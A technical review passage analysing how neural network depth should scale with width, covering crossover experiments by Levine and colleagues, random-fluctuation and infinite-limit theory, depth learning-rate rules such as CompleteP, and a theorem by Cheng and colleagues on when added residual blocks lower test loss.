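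A later version covers depths from 6 to 48 and sizes from about 1 million to 600 million parameters. For each depth, Levine and colleagues looked for the size at which a network with six more layers and the same number of parameters performs equally well. They trained networks at closely spaced sizes around each crossover. For example, to find the crossover between 24 and 30 layers, they trained 24-layer networks at seven widths from 552 to 600 and 30-layer networks at widths from 494 to 536. They found it at 94 million parameters, which corresponds to a width of 572 for 24 layers and 512 for 30 layers.

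They found five crossings in all and fitted them with

ln(m) = 5.039 + 0.0555ℓ

Under this formula, width must increase by 5.7 per cent with each added layer, doubling about every 12.5 layers. The table compares the measured widths with the fit and with a prediction with no interaction between depth and width.

| Layers | Width at the crossing | Parameters | Fitted width | Width if depth and width do not interact |
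|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 214 ± 6 | 3.3 million | 215 | 201 |
| 12 | 308 ± 12 | 14 million | 300 | 328 |
| 18 | 436 ± 20 | 41 million | 419 | 451 |
| 24 | 572 ± 12 | 94 million | 585 | 574 |
| 30 | 824 ± 16 | 244 million | 816 | 696 |

The fit explains 99.8 per cent of the variance, and its residuals are about as large as the measurement errors. But it has two adjustable constants and only five data points, so this is not a severe test.

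The last column matters because crossings are not, by themselves, evidence that depth depends on width. They also occur under the additive formula, a/m + b/ℓ + c, which has no interaction. At small sizes the width term dominates and the shallower, wider network wins. As both networks grow, the depth term becomes more important and the deeper one overtakes. Setting the two losses equal gives the width at which a network of ℓ₁ layers ties with one of ℓ₂ layers:

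m = (a/b) × ℓ₂√ℓ₁ / (√ℓ₁ + √ℓ₂)

With a/b set to 40.5, this comes fairly close to the first four measurements but underestimates the fifth, predicting a width of about 700 when the measured width is 824. The evidence that the required width grows exponentially rather than roughly in proportion to depth therefore depends heavily on a single crossing between 30 and 36 layers.

That crossing is also the most exposed to training problems. All the networks trained for one million steps on batches of 512 sequences, or about 66 billion tokens each. The learning rate rose steadily for the first 12,000 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. The appendix gives no peak learning rate and describes no tuning for individual shapes. If the chosen rate suited deep networks less well than shallow ones, the deep networks would have overtaken later than they should, and the delay would probably have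 been longest for the deepest pair. This would bend the curve upwards, as the fifth point does. Levine and colleagues repeated some runs three times to measure random variation, but repeats at the same learning rate do not reveal such a bias.

Their runs could also have tested more directly whether depth and width interact, because they included 12-layer and 36-layer networks at each of two widths, 272 and 576. But their analysis compares only networks of equal size, so it does not measure the interaction.

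### Projections to larger models

Combining the fit with the parameter count N ≈ 12ℓm² gives the network size at which a given depth is appropriate. For 24 layers, ln(m) is 5.039 + 1.332 = 6.371, which makes the width about 585 and the size 98 million parameters. For 48 layers, ln(m) is 7.703, which makes the width about 2,200 and the size 2.8 billion parameters. Doubling the depth from 24 to 48 layers therefore requires nearly four times the width and 29 times the parameters. The 48-layer networks in the experiment all had widths of 1,000 or less, so by this rule they were all too deep.

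The fit also gives the best depth for a given number of parameters. For GPT-3's 175 billion, it is about 80 layers, with a width of about 13,500. OpenAI built the model with 96 layers of width 12,288, which Levine and colleagues judged too deep for its size. By their formula, a 96-layer model should have a width of about 32,000 and 1.2 trillion parameters. For one trillion parameters, the fit gives 95 layers of width 30,000, which is only 15 more layers than it gives for GPT-3's size but more than double the width. Levine and colleagues saw this as good news for engineers, because processors can share the work of a wide layer, whereas layers have to run one after another.

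These projections go far beyond the data, since GPT-3 is about 700 times as large as the network at the largest measured crossing. The statistical error in the slope is only about 2 per cent, but the choice of formula matters far more. A quadratic curve, m = 192 + 0.69ℓ², also fits the five crossings tolerably (chi-squared is 5.8 on three degrees of freedom, compared with 2.6 for the exponential). It puts the best depth for GPT-3's size at about 124 layers, which would make the real model too shallow. Five crossings between 6 and 30 layers aren't enough to determine whether GPT-3's 96 layers are too many.

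Using the crossings as best depths also introduces a small bias. When 24 and 30 layers tie, the best network of that size probably has a depth in between. The fit assigns the crossing to 24 layers, so its recommended depths may be about three layers too low, which matters little for a large model but is a noticeable share of a small model's depth.

### How well the proof explains the data

Levine and colleagues describe the experiments as a "qualitative and quantitative match" to their theory. The qualitative claim is fair, since the theory implies that the width needed to support a given depth grows exponentially with that depth, and an exponential fits the five crossings well among simple two-constant formulas. If we directly fit a pure power law, with width proportional to some power of depth, it misses the crossings by much more than their errors.

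The depth limits from the proof and the fit don't match. The proof's threshold, ℓ = log₃(m), is equivalent to ln(m) = 1.10ℓ, but the measured slope is 0.0555, about twenty times smaller than 1.10. Tripling the width raises the limit by one layer in the proof and by 20 layers in the fit. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, the threshold is 8.6 layers according to the proof and 79 according to the fit.

The theory may predict only the form of the curve, since its constants belong to the simplified network. Softmax, normalisation and the limits of training may well prevent a real layer from tripling the number of inputs it mixes. In that case, the proof gives no reason to expect a slope of 0.0555 rather than 0.5 or 0.005, and any mechanism that requires width to grow exponentially with depth would fit the crossings equally well. The early draft suggested closer agreement, because extra depth seemed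 to stop helping after about six layers in the data of Kaplan and colleagues, and log₃(1,000) is 6.3. The later runs undermine this, since deeper networks overtake shallower ones up to 36 layers.

Below each crossing, the deeper network did worse than the shallower one of the same size, which the proof doesn't predict. If depth and width contribute alike above the threshold, the two networks should perform about equally, and the leading term in the second theorem even favours the deeper one slightly. Something else must therefore make small, deep networks worse. They could be harder to train, or their narrower vectors could hold too little information about each token. Separation rank doesn't measure this second limitation, but the additive formula represents it with its width term. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and either would produce crossing points without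 a cap on separation rank.

### Later evidence on the best depth

Later measurements haven't confirmed that the best depth grows logarithmically. In models of 0.3 million to 50 million parameters, Sun and colleagues fitted a power law in which the best depth grew as N^0.46. The best shape they trained had 6 layers at the smallest size, 20 at 10 million parameters and 40 at 50 million. The formula of Levine and colleagues gives about 11 layers at 10 million and 20 at 50 million. These depths are about half those Sun and colleagues found, but in both studies the best depth roughly doubles between the two sizes.

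Logarithmic growth is hard to recognise in small networks. Near a given depth ℓ, the formula of Levine and colleagues approximates a power law, with depth growing as the parameter count N to the power 1/(1 + 0.111ℓ). The exponent is 0.47 at 10 layers, 0.31 at 20 and 0.10 at 80. A study of small models should therefore find a fairly steep power law even if growth is logarithmic in the long run. Sun and colleagues make no claim about large models, and extending their power law to 100 billion parameters would give more than 1,000 layers.

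Fahim and Karim study larger models, from 17 million to 7 billion parameters, and report that the best depth grows as computation to the power 0.12 and the best width as computation to the power 0.34. Since N is proportional to ℓm², depth grows roughly as N^0.15. This exponent is much smaller than the one from small models, as we would expect if depth grew logarithmically. The comparison is only weak support for logarithmic growth, because the two studies differ in their data, training and range of shapes, and neither tuned the learning rate for each depth.

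One of Fahim and Karim's comparisons goes against the projections. A 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 nats higher than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. Levine and colleagues' formula gives a best depth of about 54 layers at this size, so the 64-layer model should have been closer to the best shape. The small difference in size can't account for the gap. Either the best depth at this scale is well below the projection, or using a single learning rate put the deeper model at a disadvantage.

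In the additive formula of Liu and colleagues, the best depth grows in proportion to width, and so as the cube root of N, without ever slowing to a logarithm. Developers' practice falls between this formula and that of Levine and colleagues. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) estimates that in open models the chain of sequential computation has lengthened roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. Over a thousandfold increase in size, from 100 million to 100 billion parameters, the fourth root gives a factor of 5.6, compared with 10 for the cube root and 3.2 for the formula of Levine and colleagues, which goes from 24 layers to 76. Developers choose depth partly for speed and hardware, so their choices are only indirect evidence about which depth gives the lowest loss.

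## Theories of training: random fluctuations, infinite limits and learning-rate rules

In the experiments of Levine and colleagues, small, deep transformers did worse than shallower ones of the same size, perhaps because they were harder to train. Theorists try to predict when depth will make training harder by calculating how many layers of random weights, like those in a network before training, change a signal. In a plain network, without residual connections, the effect depends on depth divided by width.

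### Random fluctuations in plain networks

Roberts and Yaida's *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), based on research with Boris Hanin, begins with a network in which each layer only multiplies a vector of length m by an m-by-m matrix. The weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/m. The signal would grow exponentially with depth if the variance were larger and fade if it were smaller.

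Suppose that the squared entries of the vector average q. Each entry of the next vector is then a Gaussian number with variance q, and the new mean square is the average of m squared Gaussian numbers. Its expected value is q, but any particular draw misses by a little. The square of a Gaussian number has a variance of 2q², and averaging m of them divides this by m. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean square by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/m. Since the factors are independent, the relative variance after ℓ layers is

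(1 + 2/m)^ℓ − 1 ≈ 2ℓ/m

where the approximation holds while ℓ is much smaller than m.

| Layers | Width | Depth/width | Standard deviation of the mean square, relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 14% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 47% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 47% |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 250% |

At a ratio of 1, most networks lose signal. The median of the final mean square is about 37 per cent of the starting value, but rare draws with very large signals keep the average at 100 per cent. Training computes gradients by passing errors back through the same matrices, so gradients fluctuate in the same way and no single step size suits every draw. Roberts and Yaida describe networks far into this regime as unusable.

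Adding a nonlinear activation function changes the constant in the term that measures these fluctuations, but not its dependence on ℓ/m. The term is about 2ℓ/m for the linear network, 5ℓ/m with ReLUs and 0.67ℓ/m with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Extra layers therefore do more harm in a plain network when the layers are narrow. This is a positive interaction between depth and width, and it does not depend on which functions the network can represent.

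### The argument for a best ratio

Roberts and Yaida argue that very small values of ℓ/m are also bad. If width goes to infinity at a fixed depth, both the fluctuations and the dependencies between units in the same layer vanish. With the scaling of weights and learning rates they use, such a network can't learn new internal representations of its inputs. The finite-width effects that make this learning possible grow as ℓ/m, like the fluctuations, so some intermediate ratio should be best.

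To estimate it, they split the k units of the output layer into two equal groups and calculate the mutual information between them, which measures how much one group's values reveal about the other's. Writing r for ℓ/m and c for the constant that depends on the nonlinearity (2, 5 or 0.67), they get

mutual information ≈ (k²/32)(cr)² − (k²(20 + 3k)/192)(cr)³

This first rises with depth and then falls, peaking at r = 4/(c(20 + 3k)). For ten outputs and a width of 1,000, the best depth is 16 layers with ReLUs and 120 with tanh.

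The exact figure is not very reliable. The calculation describes the network before training and involves no task. Roberts and Yaida assume that more mutual information at this stage is better, and they support this by intuition and by analogy with methods that learn from unlabelled data. The expansion is also less reliable at the peak, where the second term is always two-thirds as large as the first, so the terms they leave out could move the peak. The figure also depends heavily on the number of outputs. With 50,000 outputs, roughly the vocabulary of GPT-3, a ReLU network would need a width of about 190,000 to justify a single layer.

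The dependence on ℓ/m is better supported, at least for plain networks. It suggests that depth can grow in proportion to width, as in the additive loss formula of Liu and colleagues, rather than only in proportion to the logarithm of width. But modern networks have residual connections, which Roberts and Yaida expect to raise the best ratio of depth to width.

### Residual branches and the order of limits

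The branch of a residual block is the computation whose result the block adds to its input. Hayou and Yang (2023), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, study a network that divides each branch by the square root of the depth:

x_k = x_{k−1} + (1/√ℓ) W_k ReLU(x_{k−1})

The effect of this scaling is easiest to see without the ReLU. Each layer adds two terms to the mean square. The first, from the chance overlap between x and Wx, averages zero and has a relative variance of 4/(ℓm). The second, the mean square of the branch itself, adds a fraction 1/ℓ on average and fluctuates much less. Over ℓ layers, the expected mean square grows by a factor of (1 + 1/ℓ)^ℓ, which never exceeds 2.72, and the relative variances add up to about 4/m, whatever the depth. With 100 layers of width 100, the relative standard deviation is about 20 per cent, compared with 250 per cent in the plain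 network.

For the ReLU network, Hayou and Yang prove that the values in each layer approach the same Gaussian distribution whether width goes to infinity first, depth goes first, or both grow together, so the two limits commute. They don't commute in a plain network, because taking width to infinity first removes the fluctuations, while taking depth first makes them grow without bound. In simulations of plain networks with 500 layers, the outputs are nearly Gaussian at width 10,000 but have heavy tails at width 500. In a residual network with depth and width both equal to 500, they are close to Gaussian.

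Hayou and Yang bound the distance from the limit by a constant times 1/√m + 1/√ℓ. The bound is symmetric in depth and width, but they expect depth to matter less. In a very wide network, the expected mean square grows by a factor of 1.61 over 5 layers and 1.644 over 50. The limit is 1.649, so a five-layer network is already within 2.5 per cent of it.

Standard Pre-LN transformers don't scale their branches by depth, but normalisation has a similar stabilising effect. Every block receives an input of standard size and adds about the same amount to the mean square of the running sum, which therefore grows in proportion to depth. Later blocks change the sum by a smaller fraction, which is one reason for redesigning residual connections. If the blocks are linear, a calculation like the one above gives a relative variance of about 2/m at any large depth. Since this variance doesn't keep growing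 with depth, random fluctuations are a poor argument for making a Pre-LN transformer wider as it gets deeper.

### Limits during training

Hayou and Yang's proof covers only initialisation, when the weights in different layers are independent. One training step makes them dependent, because the update to each layer depends on signals that have passed through all the others. Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, extend the result to training, but only for networks without nonlinear functions. They keep the 1/√ℓ scaling and use gradient clipping, a common technique that shrinks any update larger than a set size. After any fixed number of steps, the typical distance between the output and its limit is at most a constant times 1/√m + 1/√ℓ.

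Without clipping, a weaker version of the result holds. The probability of an output far from the limit still goes to zero as width and depth grow, but after one step, the average squared output at any fixed width goes to infinity as depth increases. This happens because a few rare draws of the initial weights produce first updates so large that they dominate the average.

Zhang and Hayou also measured how quickly networks approach the limit. They trained on a small regression task with 128 examples and varied either width or depth while holding the other at 12,288. The error due to finite width fell roughly as m^(−1/2) throughout the 15 training steps. After the first few steps, the error due to finite depth fell roughly as 1/ℓ, faster than the theorem guarantees. The depth curve eventually flattened as layers were added because the remaining error came from the finite width.

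This plateau could easily be mistaken for a threshold. Suppose the error at width m and depth ℓ is 1/√m + 1/ℓ. The two terms are equal at 32 layers when the width is 1,024, and at about 110 layers when it is 12,288. On logarithmic axes, the wider network's curve therefore flattens at a greater depth, even though the error is additive and width and depth don't interact. A flattening point that moves with width is evidence of an interaction only if the curves plot the loss in nats rather than its logarithm, or if "flat" means that the gain per layer has fallen below a fixed amount.

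The theorem has not been proved for nonlinear networks. In Zhang and Hayou's experiments with five common nonlinear functions, including ReLU and tanh, networks with different ratios of width to depth gave increasingly similar outputs as they grew. These runs lasted only ten steps, far fewer than are used to train a language model.

### Depth as a substitute for hidden width

In the networks above, the residual width and the hidden width are the same. Chizat (2026), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, separates them, and they turn out to have opposite effects. Write h for the hidden width. As depth grows, the many small corrections that the blocks make merge into a smooth flow, which Chizat describes with a differential equation. For blocks that are two-layer networks, with h at least proportional to m, he proves that after a fixed number of training steps with clipped gradients, the distance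 between the real network and this limit is very likely to be at most of order

1/ℓ + √(m/(ℓh))

The first term is the error from approximating a smooth curve with ℓ straight steps. The second is a sampling error. Each hidden unit starts with random weights, and nearby layers act on almost the same vector, so their units work like extra samples for a single average. The number of samples is the total number of hidden units in the network, ℓh, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(ℓh).

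A network can therefore approach the limit of infinite hidden width without wide blocks. In one experiment, Chizat used blocks with a single hidden unit and a fixed residual width, and the network still approached the limit as he added layers. After 100 training steps, the errors across several depths ℓ and hidden widths h were close to 0.15/ℓ + 0.22/√(ℓh), with constants he adjusted by hand.

The table works out the two terms of the general bound for shapes like those of a transformer, with all constants set to 1.

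| Depth ℓ | Residual width m | Hidden width h | 1/ℓ | √(m/(ℓh)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 64 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Doubling the depth reduces the sampling error as much as doubling the hidden width. Doubling the residual width increases the error, and offsetting the increase takes twice as many hidden units in total, from more layers or wider blocks. Extra layers therefore reduce the bound more when the residual width is large and less when the hidden width is large. In a standard transformer, the hidden width is four times the residual width, so these two effects cancel and the sampling error becomes 1/(2√ℓ), which doesn't depend on width.

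A larger residual width m also brings the network closer to its infinite-width limit. This bound leaves out that benefit because Chizat's limit keeps m fixed, with a different limiting network for each value of m. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (2026), a companion paper by Chizat, Louis-Pierre Chaintron and Javier Maass, lets depth, hidden width and residual width all go to infinity, at any relative rates. It gives the first proof that training converges to a limit in this case for residual networks that learn new features. The part of the error due to finite residual width is of order 1/√m, or about 0.03 at width 1,024.

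For the standard ratio of h to m, the combined bound is of order 1/ℓ + 1/(2√ℓ) + 1/√m. Depth and width appear in separate terms, as in the additive loss formula, so the bound gives no reason to expect an interaction. But it is only an upper bound, and its constants can grow with the number of training steps. It also bounds the distance from an infinitely large network, not the loss. A smaller network could be far from that limit and still predict well if the limit is not the best predictor.

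### Rules for scaling the learning rate with depth

These limits exist only if the initial weights and the learning rate scale with network size in the right way. A set of rules for scaling them is called a parameterisation. The best-known is μP (maximal update parameterisation), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced for width. It makes the initial variance and the learning rate of the hidden weights inversely proportional to width. Engineers can then find the best learning rate on a narrow model and use it for a wide one.

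μP has no rule for depth, and there are two main proposals for adding one. Depth-μP, from Greg Yang and three colleagues, divides each branch by √ℓ, as in Hayou and Yang's network. With Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, it also divides the learning rate by √ℓ. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, propose CompleteP, which divides each branch by ℓ and leaves the learning rate unchanged as depth grows.

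In practice engineers apply these rules relative to a small model that they have already tuned. Dey and colleagues tune a model with 2 layers of width 256. A model with 64 layers of width 2,048 is 32 times as deep and 8 times as wide, which leads to these changes:

| Setting | μP | Depth-μP | CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of each branch | Unchanged | ÷ 5.7 | ÷ 32 |
| Initial variance of hidden weights | ÷ 8 | ÷ 8 | ÷ 8 |
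| Learning rate of hidden weights | ÷ 8 | ÷ 45 | ÷ 8 |
| Weight decay (a steady pull of weights towards zero) | × 8 | × 8 | × 8 |
| Adam's ε in the blocks (a constant that prevents division by zero) | ÷ 8 | ÷ 45 | ÷ 256 |

Random contributions from ℓ blocks partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √ℓ, and dividing each by √ℓ is enough to keep the sum stable. Learned changes tend to point in the same direction, so their sum grows as ℓ, and each block should change the output by only about 1/ℓ. Under the depth rule that divides each branch by ℓ, the weights can change by an amount that doesn't shrink with depth, while the rule that divides by √ℓ also requires the weight changes to shrink as 1/√ℓ.

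Such small changes limit what a block can learn. Take a block that multiplies its input by two matrices, W₁ and then W₂. Training changes their product by

W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁

The first two terms are linear in the changes and the third is not. Under depth-μP the third term shrinks relative to the others as 1/√ℓ, so its relative size at 64 layers is a quarter of that at 4. In very deep networks each block then behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, which researchers call lazy learning. Under CompleteP the terms' relative sizes don't change with depth. Dey and colleagues offer this as a heuristic explanation of why CompleteP works better. Chizat also identifies lazy learning under the 1/√ℓ rule, and extends CompleteP to networks whose hidden and residual widths don't grow in proportion.

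Greg Yang and colleagues had argued that no depth rule of this kind would keep the best learning rate constant. Dey and colleagues tested this on Pre-LN transformers with 2 to 128 layers, each trained on 300 million tokens. The best learning rate shifted with depth under the standard parameterisation, μP and depth-μP, but stayed about the same under CompleteP, where deeper models consistently reached lower losses without retuning. When they trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for compute-efficient training, the choice of learning rate mattered much less, although CompleteP still gave the lowest losses. *Transfer Paramatters* has since extended CompleteP to changes in batch size and length of training.

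### How poor tuning can look like a lack of width

When a wrong learning rate raises the loss of a deep, narrow model, an experimenter can easily blame the narrow layers. The sweep over shapes by Dey and colleagues shows how large this mistake can be. They trained models with about 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion parameters in their layers, in 7 to 10 shapes per size. The table shows how many nats higher the loss was for the deepest shape than for the best one. The results for the two smaller sizes come from longer runs, with 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20.

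| Parameters in layers | Best shape | Deepest shape | Extra loss, μP | Extra loss, depth-μP | Extra loss, CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 16 layers, width 512 | 63 layers, width 256 | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.091 |
| 300 million | 24 layers, width 1,024 | 125 layers, width 448 | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.054 |
| 1.5 billion | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.044 |

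At the largest size, switching from μP to CompleteP removes nearly half of the extra loss that seemed to come from the deep, narrow shape, without changing the shape. The remaining 0.044 nats may be due to the narrow layers, but some could still come from imperfect tuning.

CompleteP needs 11.8 per cent less computation than μP for the best 1.5-billion-parameter shape and 34.4 per cent less for the 179-layer one. Dey and colleagues derive these figures from a scaling law fitted to only three points, so the decimal places mean little. CompleteP also improves the 179-layer model's average score on standard language tests, from 52.0 per cent with μP to 54.3 per cent, the same as the best-shaped μP model.

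CompleteP also makes the choice of shape less critical. At 1.5 billion parameters, the loss stays within 1 per cent of the best down to an aspect ratio of about 12, or roughly 96 layers. With μP, the limit is an aspect ratio of about 39, or 44 layers. Changing the learning rule therefore more than doubles the usable depth, so someone who used only μP might wrongly conclude that models of this size are too narrow to make good use of more than 44 layers.

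Dey and colleagues argue that the same problem biased earlier studies of model shape, including those by Kaplan and colleagues and McLeish and colleagues, towards shallow models. Their own results only partly support this, because the best aspect ratio was the same under μP and CompleteP at every size. Poor tuning therefore exaggerated how much extra depth hurt performance, but didn't change the best shape. The bias may have been worse in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, which used the standard parameterisation and so also lacked μP's corrections for width.

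The best shapes also give evidence about how depth should grow with width. From 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the best depth doubled while the best width nearly quadrupled, so the best aspect ratio rose from 32 to 62. A constant ratio, as in Roberts and Yaida's argument or the additive formula, doesn't fit this well. The formula of Levine and colleagues gives about 20, 32 and 43 layers at the three sizes. These depths are a quarter to a third greater than the ones Dey and colleagues found, but they grow at about the same rate. This is modest support for growing width faster than depth, since there are only three sizes and the minimum at each is nearly flat.

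Poor tuning can also distort the results from a grid of depths and widths. Under the standard parameterisation, the best learning rate falls as width grows, and it shifts with depth too. If an experimenter uses one rate that suits small models for every network, the deepest and widest network is likely to be the furthest from its own best rate. Its loss will be too high, and added layers will seem to help less at large widths than they do. This could partly explain why extra layers helped so little at the largest width in Fahim and Karim's grid.

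## When an added residual block lowers test loss: a theorem and its test

Good tuning helps a deep network fit its training examples, but extra layers are useful only if they also lower the loss on new data. Cheng and colleagues start from a trained network, insert a residual block, and prove a condition under which the enlarged network has a lower risk than the original. They also trained 765 image classifiers on one dataset, and more on another, to see whether test losses follow the pattern the theory suggests. They conclude that depth keeps helping only if width and data grow with it, but their proof establishes less than that, and their experimental results have other plausible explanations.

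The theorem covers networks that normalise the running sum after each block adds its output. Pre-LN transformers leave that sum unnormalised. The argument that a new block can help also applies to them, but the bound on the statistical error the block adds does not, because it relies on normalisation to keep the vectors between blocks from growing.

### A better network one small step away

Suppose we cut the trained network at some layer and insert a new residual block there. The part below the cut turns an input into a vector z of length m, and the part above turns z into a prediction. The new block adds a correction h(z) to z. Blocks usually end with a matrix, so we can write h(z) = Vψ(z), where V is that last matrix and ψ(z) is what the block computes before it. If V is zero, adding the block doesn't change the network's predictions.

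For each example, let q be the gradient of the loss with respect to z, so each entry of q is the rate at which the loss changes with the matching entry of z. A small V moves z by Vψ(z), which changes the loss by about q · Vψ(z). Let C be the average of the matrix qψ(z)ᵀ over all examples. Setting V = −ηC, where η is a small positive number, lowers the average loss by about η times the sum of the squared entries of C. So unless C is zero, a small enough η produces a network with a lower average loss. Cheng and colleagues call this network the jumpboard model. It serves as a comparison model, which training may or may not improve on.

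Such a step can still exist after the old network is fully trained, because training finds only the improvements that the network's own weights can make. Suppose z and ψ are single numbers and there are two equally common kinds of example, one with q = 1 and ψ = 1 and the other with q = −1 and ψ = 0. Moving z by the same amount for both kinds doesn't change the average loss, because the two effects cancel. But C is ½, and setting V to −0.01 lowers z by 0.01 for the first kind only, which cuts the average loss by 0.005.

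*Quantifying Depth Sufficiency in Residual Neural Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same authors, proves the converse. If C is zero at every place where a block could go, no gradient step from zero output lowers the loss to first order. Larger steps or the randomness of ordinary training might still lower it.

### Gain minus cost

The theorem compares three quantities:

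- D is the amount by which the comparison model's risk is below the old network's.
- T is the optimisation gain, the further fall in training loss that training achieves beyond the comparison model.
- E is a bound on the gap between training loss and risk. It holds at once for every network that the enlarged architecture can represent with weights of limited size.

With high probability,

risk of new network ≤ risk of old network − D − T + 2E

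The bound E appears twice because the proof uses it once to go from risk to training loss for the comparison model, and again to go from training loss back to risk for the new network. So, with that probability, the added block helps whenever D + T is greater than 2E. Here are two cases with invented numbers.

| D | T | E | D + T | 2E | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | Risk falls by at least 0.03 |
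| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | Risk rises by at most 0.02, and may fall |

Cheng and colleagues also prove two versions for the loss on a finite test set. One replaces D with D/2 and adds 6 exp(−kD²/(8B²)) to the probability of failure, where k is the number of test examples and B is the largest possible loss. With 10,000 test images and B = 1, this added term is 5 per cent or less only if D is at least about 0.06. If D is 0.01, the term exceeds 1 and the result guarantees nothing.

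The other version avoids this problem by measuring D on the test set, where it can be negative. However, the penalty rises to 2(E_train + E_test), because the bound must also hold on the test sample. E shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples, so with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, E_test is about 2.2 times E_train. In the passing case above, the penalty would rise from 0.06 to about 0.19, and the gain of 0.09 would no longer be enough.

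Both versions need T to be at least zero. Cheng and colleagues guarantee this with a fallback rule that keeps the comparison model if the trained network has a higher training loss. They need the rule for the proof, but engineers don't build networks this way. When D refers to the true risk, they couldn't, because finding the comparison model would require the gradient over the whole data distribution. In practice, a badly tuned deep network can have a higher training loss than a shallower one. The rule excludes that case, so the theorem can't be used to predict when it happens.

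The inequality applies to any enlargement that contains the old network, including a wider one. If we use the old network itself as the comparison model, D is zero, T is the whole fall in training loss, and the same proof shows that the risk falls if T is greater than 2E. Any link between depth and width needs a separate argument.

### The role claimed for width

As a network gets deeper and fits better, the gradients shrink and adding a block helps less. Cheng and colleagues call a network the "deepest model" when no inserted block can improve it to first order. They argue that near this point the remaining signal is so weak that a direction that lowers the training loss may not lower the test loss, and that the same direction is more likely to lower both in a wider network.

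Let g_train be the average of q over the training examples and g_test its average over the test examples. Moving z a little in the direction opposite to g_train lowers the test loss if the dot product of the two averages is positive. The probability that it isn't is at most

4v/(nS) + 4v/(kS) + 4vW/(nkS²)

Here n and k are the numbers of training and test examples, and S is the squared length of the true average gradient, which is the signal. The noise enters through v, a limit on the variance of q in any single direction, and W, the total variance over all m entries. (The main text of the paper also divides the second term by n, which is a misprint. The proof in its appendix gives the form above.)

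If every entry of q carries some signal, S grows in proportion to width while v stays the same, so failure is less likely in a wider network. The table uses 50,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples, and a variance of 1 for each entry of q, so v = 1 and W = m.

| Signal | Width | S | First two terms | Last term | Bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: average of 0.1 per entry | 64 | 0.64 | 0.00075 | 0.000001 | 0.08% |
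| Strong: average of 0.1 per entry | 256 | 2.56 | 0.00019 | 0.0000003 | 0.02% |
| Weak: average of 0.005 per entry | 64 | 0.0016 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Weak: average of 0.005 per entry | 256 | 0.0064 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 12.5% |
| Weak: same total signal as at width 64 | 256 | 0.0016 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Above 100% |

When the signal is strong, failure is so rare at either width that widening the network hardly matters. Quadrupling the width helps more when the signal is weak, cutting the bound on the failure probability from 50 to 12.5 per cent. Cheng and colleagues link depth to width in this way, since a deep network has a weak signal and so needs more width.

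They simplify the bound to order 1/(nm) + 1/(km), dropping the last term because it is of order 1/(nkm). That is correct if the signal per entry stays fixed as the width grows. But the ratio of the last term to the sum of the other two is W/((n + k)S), which is 1/600 for the strong signal in the table and 2/3 for the weak one. The simplified rate is therefore least accurate close to the deepest model, where width is supposed to matter. If the total signal S doesn't grow with width, the last term grows in proportion to width, and widening the network makes the bound worse, as in the bottom row.

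Cheng and colleagues make inconsistent assumptions about whether S grows with width. In an appendix, they derive a power law for the loss by assuming that S depends only on how far the risk is above its minimum. When they discuss reliability, they assume that S is also proportional to width. Under the second assumption, the depth that a given width supports grows as (m × the smaller of n and k)^(β/(1+β)), where β describes how quickly the signal fades as the risk falls. With β = 1, doubling the depth takes four times the width. Depth would then grow faster than the logarithm of width that Levine and colleagues find, but slower than in direct proportion to width, as in the additive loss formula. Cheng and colleagues don't measure β.

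Oddly, the supported depth depends on k, the size of the test set. In the table, five-sixths of the sum of the first two terms comes from 4v/(kS), which accounts for noise in the test sample. Collecting more test images would reduce that term without changing the network. Much of the benefit of width in this bound therefore comes from making an existing gain easier to detect.

The bound also uses only the average gradient, so it describes a block that moves z by the same vector for every example. A bias (a constant that a layer adds to its output) can do that without a new block. In the earlier example with two kinds of input, the average gradient is zero even though the new block helps. If a trained network has a bias just before the cut, the average training gradient at the cut will be close to zero at any depth. A small S is then a sign that the bias is well trained, and it is little evidence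 of whether another layer would help.

### How large the cost bound is

Width also raises the cost. The main part of the bound is

E ≈ 2B√(2N log(…)/n)

where N is the number of weights in the whole enlarged network, and the logarithm contains √n, the depth and limits on the size of the weights. N grows as ℓm², so doubling the width roughly doubles E, while doubling the depth raises it by about 41 per cent. If each layer can amplify changes in the layer below, the logarithm can itself grow in proportion to depth, and then doubling the depth doubles E too. To hold the cost steady, the number of training examples has to grow at least as fast as the square of the width. The theorem therefore contains one effect of width that favours the added block and one that counts against it, and it doesn't establish which is larger.

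The bound is far too large to be useful for the networks in the experiments. The smallest network has 8 layers, 4 channels in its narrowest stage and about 5,000 weights. With 50,000 training images, √n alone adds 5.4 to the logarithm, and E is about 2.1B, roughly twice the largest possible loss. For the largest network, with about 26 million weights, E is about 150B. Neither D nor T can be greater than B, so D + T can't exceed 2E for any of the trained networks. Reducing E to 0.03B, as in the worked cases with B = 1, would take about 440 million images even for the smallest network.

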